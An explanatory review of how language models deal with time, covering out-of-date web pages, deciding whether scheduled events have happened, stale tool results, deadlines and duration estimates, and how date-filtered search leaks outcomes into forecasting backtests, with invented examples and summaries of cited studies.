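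Suppose a user asks on 6 December 2026, "Who chairs the Larkfield Port Authority?" The search returns three pages, all invented for this example.

| Page | Date shown | What the page states | Date of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper profile | 1 December 2026 | Anna Brandt chairs the authority and "took over last year" | 8 May 2023 |
| Press release | 12 March 2025 | David Osei became chair on 10 March 2025 | 12 March 2025 |
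| News report | 20 October 2026 | Maria Lind, "named port chair", will succeed Osei on 1 January 2027 | 20 October 2026 |

The newspaper moved to a new website on 1 December, and the software put that date on every old article. A model that relies on the page with the newest date will answer "Anna Brandt", who left almost 21 months ago. The phrase "last year" makes the mistake harder to notice because it means 2025 when counted from the date shown, so Brandt could seem to have taken over after Osei.

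The profile's web address contains "2023/05/08", which gives its real date. Lu and Setiawan treat a date in the address as the most reliable sign of when a page appeared. Correcting the profile's date makes the October news report the newest page, but a model that picks the name in its headline will still answer incorrectly with "Maria Lind", whose term hasn't started.

A better rule is to work out the period that each statement covers and choose the one that includes the date in the question:

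start ≤ date asked about < end

Brandt was chair from 2022 until 10 March 2025, when Osei took over. Osei remains chair until 1 January 2027, when Lind's term begins. The chair on 6 December 2026 is therefore David Osei. If the user had asked who was chair in June 2024, the same rule would give Brandt, and the oldest page would be the right one to use.

The rule still works only if the model has found every change. The October report shows that Osei was in office on 20 October, but he could have resigned in November. Before answering, the model should search for news of his departure or a temporary replacement.

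### Evidence for choosing by period

Fan and colleagues' legal database stores the dates when each version of a statute was in force and returns only versions that applied at the time of the case. In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the agent using it found the old inheritance law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one. The other agents applied the Civil Code of 2021 and reached the opposite conclusion.

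When asked to recite an article of law as it stood in a given year, the agent scored 97 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text, compared with 63 for the best other model. Much of that advantage may come from having the exact text of the statutes, which most of the other systems lacked. The comparison doesn't show how much the date filter contributed.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested a related method on software facts that change, such as configuration settings. When models had to answer from ordinary search results, they gave an outdated value for 15–40% of questions. Removing outdated values before the search reduced this to 0–3%.

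Both systems work with collections in which people or programs have recorded when one fact replaced another. Web pages seldom include that information, so a model searching the web has to work out when each fact was true from whatever dates it can find. If it can't, it can still name the most recent holder it found and give the date of the evidence.

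## Telling what has already happened and how much time has passed

A page with the right date may not make clear whether the event it describes has happened, so a model has to infer whether the event is past, pending or cancelled, and often how long ago it happened. During a long task, the model also has to keep track of the time since its last message or search, because a correct result can become wrong within hours.

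Calculating with dates is often easier than recognizing that an event has already happened, and software can do the calculation for the model. Several models that calculate dates correctly still tell users to prepare for an appointment that was a month ago.

### From a scheduled date to an outcome

To decide whether a scheduled event has happened, a model needs today's date, the event's most recently announced date and a report of the outcome. It needs today's date first, because 20 November is in the future on 6 November and in the past on 6 December. The organisers may have moved the event, so the model should look for a postponement as well as a result.

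| What the search finds | Today is before the scheduled date | Today is after the scheduled date |
|---|---|---|
| No later news | Pending | Outcome unknown |
| A cancellation | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| A new date | Compare today with the new date | Compare today with the new date |
| A report that it took place | It was early, or the report is about another event | It took place |

Like the council's page about the Larkfield Tunnel, a report written before the scheduled date can't confirm the outcome. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that adding news articles made models' forecasts less accurate in some subjects, partly because the models gave rumours too much weight.

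If the date has passed and there is no later news, the model has to decide what the silence means. Let p be the probability that the event would go ahead, and r the probability that a search would find a report if it did. If nobody reports events that didn't happen, the probability that the event took place, given an empty search, is:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the probability before searching that an event has happened, is 90%. For a national election, r, the chance that a search would find a report of the event if it had happened, might be 99%, and an empty search would lower the probability to about 8%. For a village committee meeting, r might be 20%, and an empty search would lower it only to about 88%.

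*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a US attack on Greenland. Everyone would hear about one, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it hasn't happened. But agents in the same paper, using Gemini 3 Pro, wrongly resolved a question about whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list in late 2025. The Treasury could have added the names without search results mentioning it, so the agents would have done better to check the list itself.

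A model may also guess at missing information. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that the most common errors of OpenForecaster 8B, a small forecasting model, occurred when the retrieved articles lacked the necessary fact. In one case the model wrote that its articles gave no certification date, then answered 15 August, though it gave that answer a probability of only 20%. The correct date was 15 July.

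If a prompt names an event but no year, a model may write as if the event is over. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tests models on sentence openings such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The models favoured the past tense even for future events, probably because people mostly write such sentences after the event.

### A forecast for a quarter that is over

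A forecast is out of date once the period it covers has ended and the results are out, but the page containing it usually stays online unchanged. Suppose that on 6 December 2026 a user asks, "What's the outlook for Brightwater Cycles' third-quarter sales?" The company is invented.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 January 2026 | A market report forecast third-quarter sales of $420 million, up 5% from $400 million a year earlier |
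| 30 September 2026 | The quarter ended |
| 29 October 2026 | The company reported sales of $372 million, down 7% |

The model searches for "Brightwater Q3 2026 sales outlook". The word "outlook" matches the January report better than it matches the results, so the report comes first. The model answers, "Third-quarter sales are expected to reach $420 million, up 5%."

The answer repeats its source accurately, but the quarter ended 67 days ago and the results came out 38 days ago. The user now believes that sales are growing when they have fallen. If the model had compared the end of the quarter with today's date before searching, it could have searched for the results instead. A good answer would be that sales were $372 million, about 11% below the January forecast.

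Between 30 September and 29 October, the quarter was over but its results weren't public, so the forecast was still useful as an estimate. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research agents, lists confusing the end of a reporting period with the publication date as an error. In its example, a program bases a December decision on an annual report because the reporting period ends that month, although the company doesn't publish the report until March.

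"Third quarter" can also mean different months. *FinRetrieval* (2026) found that confusing periods, such as fiscal and calendar quarters, was the most common error pattern when agents retrieved financial data. If Brightwater's financial year ran from July to June, the third quarter of its 2026 financial year would have ended on 31 March.

*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) examined a financial research agent already in use. In one run, the agent read a company's 2024 annual report even though the 2025 report was in the same search results. Since the search had already found the right document, the paper proposed instructing the agent to check which period a report covers.

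Forecasting systems can also miss events that have already happened. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) reviewed the 100 worst errors of a fine-tuned GPT-4o that predicted whether company mergers would go through. GPT-5 attributed 60 of them to missing, outdated or incorrect information in the prompt. In one case, the model forecast a 45% chance for a merger that was later completed. It lacked the information that both groups of shareholders had already approved the merger by a large majority.

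That figure combines three problems and covers only the worst errors, so it doesn't show how often outdated information spoils a forecast. None of these studies measured how often models present an expired forecast as the current outlook. A researcher could do so by asking models about recently ended quarters and checking whether they give the result or an old forecast.

### Advice for an appointment that has passed

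*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice that a booked event is over. In one conversation, a user booked a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant's notes covered fasting and which documents to bring. The user returned on 5 June and asked how to plan the evening. A good answer would neither tell the user to prepare for the check-up nor assume that the user had attended.

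The researchers used 14 kinds of event in the main comparison, including visa interviews and thesis defences. They kept the conversation and the question the same and changed only the date. The models could call a clock tool to check the current time.

The four models, out of five, that showed their reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the question didn't include the date. But after the appointment had passed, 42 of 92 answers still treated it as upcoming even though the model had checked the clock.

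| Model | Treated the past appointment as upcoming | Gave acceptable advice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 of 24 | 3 of 23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| hy3 | 3 of 24 | 17 of 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 18 of 20 |

The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, never checked the clock after the appointment date and treated the event as upcoming in 25 of 26 answers.

On 350 direct questions, such as whether one date came before another, the five models were right 96% of the time, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the errors. Most also noticed that the appointment had passed. Across three versions of the test, Su and colleagues examined 346 answers with visible reasoning. In 116 of them, the model reasoned that the date had passed and then told the user to prepare for the appointment anyway.

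The researchers then gave the models more help and compared matching cases.

| Information added | Treated as upcoming without it | Treated as upcoming with it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the question | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| The clock's reading, before the model began its answer | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Both dates and a statement that the appointment had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

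Stating that the appointment had passed eliminated this error, but it may have encouraged answers that assumed, without evidence, that the user had attended. A word search found words associated with completion in 102 of the 189 answers given after this statement. The search also counted hedged phrases such as "if you have completed it", so the number of unfounded assumptions is probably lower.

The models didn't make fewer mistakes after a longer gap. When they received the clock's reading in advance, they treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

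The design may overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. The notes included an old plan to rest "tonight" and resume preparing the next day, and the user also asked about "tonight", so a model could easily mistake the old plan for one about the new evening. The conversations were also synthetic and in Chinese, and Su and colleagues didn't test Claude, GPT or Gemini models. The difference between the two DeepSeek versions suggests that newer models can avoid the error without being told that the date has passed.

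### What date arithmetic can and cannot fix

Some calendar calculations are harder than subtracting one date from another. For example, when clocks go forward in the United States, the minute after 1:59 is 3:00. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests language models on clock changes like this, as well as time zones, the international date line and numbered weeks. On 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano gave exactly the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 58%, while four small open models scored between 10% and 28%.

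Some of those errors were only in the format. Spelling out the required format and the time conventions raised the score of the open model Phi-4 from 28% to 45%. Fine-tuning helped much more on questions like those in the training set, where open models scored 75–87%, than on the realistic questions, where they scored 37–45%. The tests included none of the leading models of December 2026.

Older models were even worse at converting dates between calendars. *SPAN* (2025) found an average accuracy of 34.5%, with worse results for future dates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the stronger models it tested.

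Ordinary software can do much of this work. The generated questions in *When 1+1 ≠ 2* rely on a standard programming library that contains the rules for time zones and clock changes. A model that can run code could use the same library, but it would still have to recognise when a question needs a calculation and supply the right dates and places.

A benchmark score for "temporal reasoning" is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will notice an expired forecast. Training on one such benchmark also may not help with another. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on questions labelled as date arithmetic or as understanding the order and relations of events. Average accuracy rose by 7 to 23 percentage points on the dataset used for training, but changed by between −3 and +1 points on another dataset of the same kind.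 All these questions were explicitly about time, so the study didn't test whether the models would take the date into account unprompted.

### Tool results that go out of date

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as search engines, databases and booking systems. Each tool result describes things as they were when the agent made the request. If a user asks for a share price at 10:00 and again at 14:00, the agent should look it up again at 14:00, but it can reuse an earlier result for the radius of the Earth.

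*ChurnBench* (2026) separates freshness errors from reasoning errors. An answer is a freshness error if it was right when the system retrieved the data but is wrong now, and a reasoning error if it was wrong at both times.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models call a tool again when an earlier result may be out of date. They built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from published regulations, which seldom change, to stock markets. Each conversation ended with a question that the model could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. They made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question.

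At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference and compared 18 models with the human choices:

alignment = ½ × (share of tool calls where people wanted one + share of direct answers where people wanted one)

A model that always calls a tool gets all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

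The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model reached 65% even with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, even when people thought the old result was good enough. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they partly estimated the age of a result from the number of messages since.

The Qwen3 models' visible reasoning helps explain the low scores. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and no more than 16% contained a general time word such as "date" or "hour". Telling models to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the others. Fine-tuning small open models on the human choices greatly improved their performance on scenarios they hadn't seen.

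Stating the elapsed time directly also helped little, whereas Su and colleagues eliminated the error in their study by stating that the appointment had passed. Their hint gave the model the answer, but a model told that three hours have passed must still judge whether a hotel is likely to have sold its last room in that time.

The human choices are preferences, so a model that checks more often than people would like may still give correct answers. The models are also old by December 2026 standards. But not checking can lead to serious errors in fast-changing subjects. *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for financial search, notes that a value can be correct when someone records it and wrong a day later.

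Software can take over some of this judgement. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes recording the source of each tool result and replacing the result in the model's context when the source changes. This suits files and databases that the system can monitor, but it would be harder to apply to web pages whose owners don't announce their edits.

### Working to a deadline

An agent with a deadline has to keep track of time while it works. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract with a time limit of four, five or six minutes. They counted speaking time against the limit at 150 words a minute and told both copies this rate, so the copies could have estimated much of the elapsed time from the length of their messages.

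When the researchers stated the deadline only at the start, the ChatGPT version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%). When each message also showed the remaining time, it reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). The offers were about equally generous in both conditions, but the models accepted them more often when they could see the remaining time. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, 98–100% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the model could negotiate under pressure.

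A repeated reminder to act with urgency, without any numbers, produced more deals than the countdown did, so lack of information about the time doesn't fully explain the failures. The lack of a prompt to compromise may have contributed just as much.

In May 2026, the researchers also told models to work out for themselves how much time had passed and how much was left. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

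| Model | Deadline stated once | Told to track the time | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 (ChatGPT version) | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Telling the models how much time remained helped all three, while instructing them to track it helped only two. Results from other models were less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in either of the original conditions, so it is unclear whether its problem was poor timing or poor negotiation.

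Training may make models better at using a clock. *Timely Machine* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check its remaining time with a tool. With the time limit cut by a quarter, the trained model finished more tasks on time than models such as Qwen3-8B.

### Estimating how long the work takes

Models often misjudge how long their own work takes when they have no clock. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text. GPT-5's typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The estimates of two small open models had no clear relation to the actual times.

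The models seem to have judged duration by how difficult a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was faster, GPT-5 picked the slower task only twice. The models' estimates were also unreliable after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took eight seconds, and 30 seconds for agent tasks that took ten minutes.

Much of the time an agent takes also depends on things outside the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running tools took 54–73% of the total time, so an agent couldn't have predicted the total from its writing speed alone.

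Newer models do better when they can see the time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three of them on 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming and research. Each model ran in its usual software, Claude Code for Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex for the two OpenAI models, and could check a clock. The researchers asked the models to forecast how long a task would take, to work for a set time, and to estimate how long a finished task had taken.

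An error of 2× in this table means that the typical answer or running time was twice or half what it should have been.

| Model | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Error in following the requested time | Error in forecasts | Error in recall without time cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2× | 2.9× | 2.6× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8× | 3.8× | 5.4× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9× | 2.6× | 2.6× |

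The models' ability to keep to a requested time was separate from their ability to forecast how long they would take. Astra kept closest to the requested times, but Fable's forecasts were slightly better. All three usually forecast longer times than they took.

In the recall test of 23 tasks, the models depended heavily on timestamps. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, their estimates were almost exact. With their normal session records, which contained timestamps and the duration of tool calls, Sol's typical error was 1.07×. It rose to 5.4× when the researchers removed those cues. Much of the increase for Sol and Astra came from ten short exam questions. Excluding those questions, the three models' errors were between 1.4× and 2.0×.

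Fable generally stopped when it considered the task finished, except on open-ended work that it could keep improving, so its 4% doesn't show that it can't read a clock. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, it worked only 1.9 times longer, while Astra worked 12.1 times longer. Running each model in the other's software changed this pattern only slightly.

An agent may finish on time without having used the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 agent tasks that Astra finished on time. In 11 it was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then paused until the time was up. For nearly two thirds of all tasks, the score was the same with the longest time limit as with the shortest.

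## Forecasting tests in which search reveals the outcome

Researchers use backtests to score a model without waiting for new events, but the score measures forecasting only if the model can't look up the answers. When the model can search, researchers usually rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude pages published after the supposed forecast date.

Date filters often fail because website owners change pages without changing their dates, and search engines misdate other pages. The ranking of old pages can also reflect later events, and the choice of questions can reveal some answers before the model searches.

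### How a date filter is meant to work

On Google, a researcher can add `before:2026-10-01` to a query to exclude pages from that day onwards. The cutoff is often the day the question opened on a forecasting site, so in theory the model finds only what a human forecaster could have found that day.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, compare this with what a fair test would need. Here t is the forecast date and T is the later day on which the researcher runs the test:

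fair evidence = what the search returned at t  
date-filtered evidence = what the search returns at T, limited to pages dated t or earlier

A strict date filter drops pages without a publication date, even if they were online at t. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a publication date. The filter also keeps a page that someone rewrote after t if the page still has its old date.

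In the earlier example of a backtest on whether the Larkfield Tunnel would be open, the forecast date was 1 October 2026, so the council's page dated 14 September passes the date filter. Suppose the employee who corrected the telephone number on 20 November had also changed "will reopen" to "reopened". The page would still have its September date and would give the model the answer.

### What date-filtered searches returned

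*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured how often this happens. The researchers took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They ran the queries through Google with the date limit set to each question's opening day and collected about 100 pages per question, or 38,879 in total. They did the same with DuckDuckGo's date filter, which returned usable results for 389 questions.

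The open model gpt-oss-120b then judged each page. It received the question, the correct answer, the date limit and the page's text, and scored the page from 0 to 4:

- 0: no later information, or none that matters to the question
- 1: later information on the same topic that wouldn't change a forecast
- 2: a weak hint about the outcome
- 3: a major signal, such as the answer to part of the question
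- 4: the answer itself

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages judged | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page scoring 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with a page scoring 3 or more | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with a page scoring 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people also scored 134 of the pages. The model's scores matched theirs on 76% of these pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

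Even a rare error by the judge could inflate the last three rows, because one page is enough to count a question. If no page leaked but the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, it would still flag 39% of questions:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The human check can't rule out false alarms among the flagged pages, because its sample had at least 19 pages at each score level and so far more high-scoring pages than an ordinary search would return. But most of the flagged pages can't be false alarms, because they greatly improved the forecasts of a model that was given them. The judge may also have missed some leaks, since it was given only selected passages from long pages.

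A model that reads five pages will find fewer that reveal the outcome than one that reads 100, so the share of forecasts compromised by leaks depends on how much the model reads.

Leaks were more common for older questions. For questions that opened in 2021 or 2022, about 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information, compared with 34.5% for 2023 and 26.6% for 2025. (The set had no questions from 2024.) This is consistent with leaks accumulating as people edit pages, though they were common even for the most recent questions.

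### Four ways past the filter

A date-limited search can reveal an outcome by returning a page that was updated after the limit. One question, with a date limit of 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google returned a research institute's database of North Korean missile launches. The institute first published the database in 2017 but kept adding launches through 2023, so the page contained the answer.

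Financial data has the same problem. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that many databases no longer include the original figures. A model asked to forecast as an investor in 2000 would use numbers that no investor had at the time.

**Related-article boxes.** For the same missile question, Google also returned a 2016 article whose main text had not changed. The website had later added a box of related articles, including an extract that described a launch in December 2023. A researcher who checked only the main text would have missed that extract.

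**Omissions that reveal the outcome.** Another question, opened on 7 October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. It didn't mention a war, so a model could reasonably conclude that there had been none. The judge could give such pages at most a 3, because an omission is weaker evidence than a statement. The timeline's web address contains "2025/06", so even a simple address check would have caught this page.

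**Wrong timestamps.** For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search had a date limit of 18 November 2021. It returned a page that listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining in 2023. Some researchers also check the date shown on each page, but this page would have passed that check too.

### How much leaks improve the score

To see how the leaks affect forecasts, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of pages from the Google searches. They used 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's training data ended.

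| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did about as well as if it had always answered 50%. With strongly leaking pages, its mean score more than halved (lower is better). In the median forecast, the model gave the correct outcome a probability of about 70% without search and about 88% with leaks.

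Even when pages gave the answer outright, the mean score was still 0.129. The prompt stated that the question's criteria had not yet been met, which may have led the model to discount some pages reporting that they had. The researchers suggest that the extra pages with a score of 3 helped by confirming the answer.

These figures can't show how much leaks inflate the score of a whole backtest. The researchers chose the 93 questions because at least one page had given the answer away. If 41% of the questions in a backtest improved by as much as these did and the rest didn't change, the mean score would fall by about 0.055 instead of 0.134:

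0.41 × (0.242 − 0.108) ≈ 0.055

When the researchers supplied the pages that revealed the outcome, they also removed the pages that didn't. In an ordinary search, the model would have to notice a few revealing pages among dozens of others.

Using gpt-oss-120b as both judge and forecaster may also exaggerate the effect. If the model misreads a page as pointing to the right answer, that misreading may lead it both to flag the page as a leak and to make a better forecast. Another forecaster might gain less from the same page.

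Tao and colleagues ran a newer test that didn't select questions for leakage. On 14 September 2026 they began storing search results for open questions on two prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Once questions had settled, they repeated the searches for 60 of them using each search service's date filter. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from both sets of results.

| Search results | Questions with the outcome all but stated | Brier score |
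|---|---|---|
| Tavily, stored before the outcome | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, date-filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date-filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date-filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |

Most of the 10% in the first row were false alarms or results that were already public. Exa's filter removed every page dated after the limit, but it let through pages with no date, which made up 61% of its results. Serper, which supplies Google's results, still returned some pages dated after the limit. The improvement with Serper was too small to distinguish from chance.

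Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports or culture. A match organiser may replace the preview with the final score at the same web address, so searches may reveal the outcome more often for these subjects than for politics or economics.

Across all 144 settled questions, the markets' prices had a Brier score of 0.176, and none of the five models beat that score when given search results stored before the outcome. A researcher who had used Exa's date filter instead would have concluded, because of the leaks, that Gemini forecast far better than the market.

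### Rankings that reflect later events

A search engine can leak information even if every page it returns is old and unchanged. When a researcher asks Google for pages from 2018, Google still ranks them with today's software, which may favour pages that became important later.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives several examples of date-limited searches whose results appear to reflect later events. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned a misdated page first, but near the top was an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with the date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "Yamal",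 limited to pages from the first half of 2022, returned a fan forum's discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14 years old, among its top five results.

No one has the rankings that Google would have produced on those dates, so the paper treats these cases as strong hints rather than proof. It also compares two searches with a date limit of 2022. The search for "October 7" returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack on Israel was in October 2023. The search for "June 18" returned ordinary pages about the date that didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on 18 June 1815.

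This kind of leak is harder to remove than a late edit because the hint comes from the order of the search results. Each page may be exactly as it was in 2018, so checking the pages one by one will not reveal the problem.

### Questions that give away their answers

A model can sometimes work out the answer to a question from the fact that the researcher is asking it. Suppose someone in 2021 asked, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" By 2025 the answer was known to be no, so a researcher could use the question in a backtest. Nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore answer correctly without knowing anything about her health.

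*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found this problem in earlier datasets. One contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early in the same way. In a second dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer given that they had resolved by August 2024.

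The paper also examined the daily news questions in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, which a language model wrote from articles published after the events. It estimated that over 90% of the questions were too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. News outlets seldom report that such a thing didn't happen, so a question this specific suggests that the answer is yes.

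The 90% is a subjective estimate, and it doesn't mean that 90% of the answers were obvious. Firmer evidence comes from a separate test, in which the researchers trained a small language model from 2021 on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones, without any articles. It chose the right answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model had no information about 2024, so it must have been using patterns in how the questions were written. On questions from two forecasting sites, where guessing would give 50%, it scored only 55% and 59%.

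Questions written from news articles can also leave out important outcomes. If a company closes early in 2025, few articles later that year will mention it, so software that writes questions from those articles is unlikely to ask about its third-quarter revenue. That would have been a reasonable question in 2024, and the correct answer would have been zero.

A researcher can avoid the Queen Elizabeth problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. Questions written after the event need more care. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) take upcoming events from calendars and news published before the forecast date. For economic data, they set the threshold by a fixed rule so that the outcome can't influence it. One question, posed as if on 1 July 2026, is whether UK growth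 in the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. However, they acknowledge that some questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible.

The choice of sources can also bias which questions a test includes. According to Wang and colleagues, Hindcast, a backtest that uses Reddit posts, keeps only markets where the posts strongly supported the side that later won. A model that simply follows the posts will therefore look like a good forecaster.

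### Filtering pages with a model

One way to reduce leaks is to have a second language model read each search result and remove any that contain information from after the forecast date. This can catch an updated page or a related-article box that the date filter missed.

Filters can miss leaks, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that removing a page correctly can also distort the test. Suppose that on 28 September a newspaper predicted that the Larkfield Tunnel would stay closed until January, and in November it added a line saying the tunnel had reopened. The filter removes the whole article. A forecaster on 1 October would have read the prediction and might have believed it, but the model never sees it, so its score may be too good even though nothing leaked.

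The filter can introduce a new bias if it is given the outcome, as it is in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). Wang and colleagues report that the filter withheld a forecast of award nominations because it matched the result, although the forecast was published two days before the announcement and a human forecaster could have used it.

Their own filter is given neither the question nor the answer. It first removes menus, recommendation lists and boxes of live content, then checks whether the remaining text was public before the forecast date. If the timing is unclear, it withholds the page. The forecasting model never receives the search engine's own titles and extracts, since they may have been written more recently than the page. In the runs that used only web search, the filter withheld 16% of 302,561 pages.

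The researchers repeated 3,087 of these decisions with the filter set to reason for longer. It made the same decision for 95.7% of the pages and flagged 14 previously passed pages as revealing later information. This shows that the filter is fairly consistent, but both settings could miss the same leaks.

### Masking by date in OracleProto

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, combine a date filter with a model that checks the content. They also exclude questions that the tested model might know from training. A question is allowed only if:

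model's cutoff ≤ forecast date < resolution date

The forecast date is the day before the recorded resolution date. The tested model writes the search query, and the test software adds a date limit that the model can't change. A second model, which isn't given the question, then checks the title, address, date and text of each result. It removes any result that mentions a later event, even a scheduled one, along with any uncertain cases.

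To measure the effect of each safeguard, Ma and colleagues had four models answer 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions three times under each of three conditions. They stored the search results beforehand, so the date-only and fully filtered conditions drew on the same pages. Scores range from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and random guessing would average 34.

| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
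|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the content filter raised every model's score by 13 to 16 points. In the main benchmark, only 11 points separated the best and worst of 27 model configurations. A weaker model tested with only a date limit could therefore seem better than a stronger one tested with both the date limit and the filter.

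Some of that 13 to 16 points comes from legitimate evidence that the filter removed. The filter kept only 40–43% of the results and discarded schedules and predictions that a forecaster could properly have used. On a question about the nominees for the Hugo Awards for science fiction, it removed a page from September 2025 because it wrongly dated the page after April 2026. One model searched for the list of nominees four times, received four usable results out of a possible 20, and named only one of the four correct nominees.

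To check for leaks the filter had missed, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol review 10,000 of the results that had passed it. The model flagged 137 (1.37%) for reporting later events. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results. That finding is consistent with a leak rate of up to about 0.3% among unflagged results, so the total could be slightly higher.

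A rate of 1.37% per result means a higher rate per forecast. GLM-5 had an average of 7.6 results left after filtering in each attempt. If leaks were spread evenly, about one attempt in ten would include at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0137)^7.6 ≈ 0.10

Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the true share of attempts may be lower.

The cutoff date can also be wrong for a particular question. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The dataset recorded the resolution date as 8 June, so the model could use pages dated up to 7 June, but a report of the result was already online on 7 June. GPT-5.3 Codex found the report when set to low reasoning effort and gave the right answer in all three attempts. At its default setting, it didn't search and got no credit. The filter followed its rules, but the question was no longer a forecast. To prevent this, a researcher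 has to find out when the result first became public.

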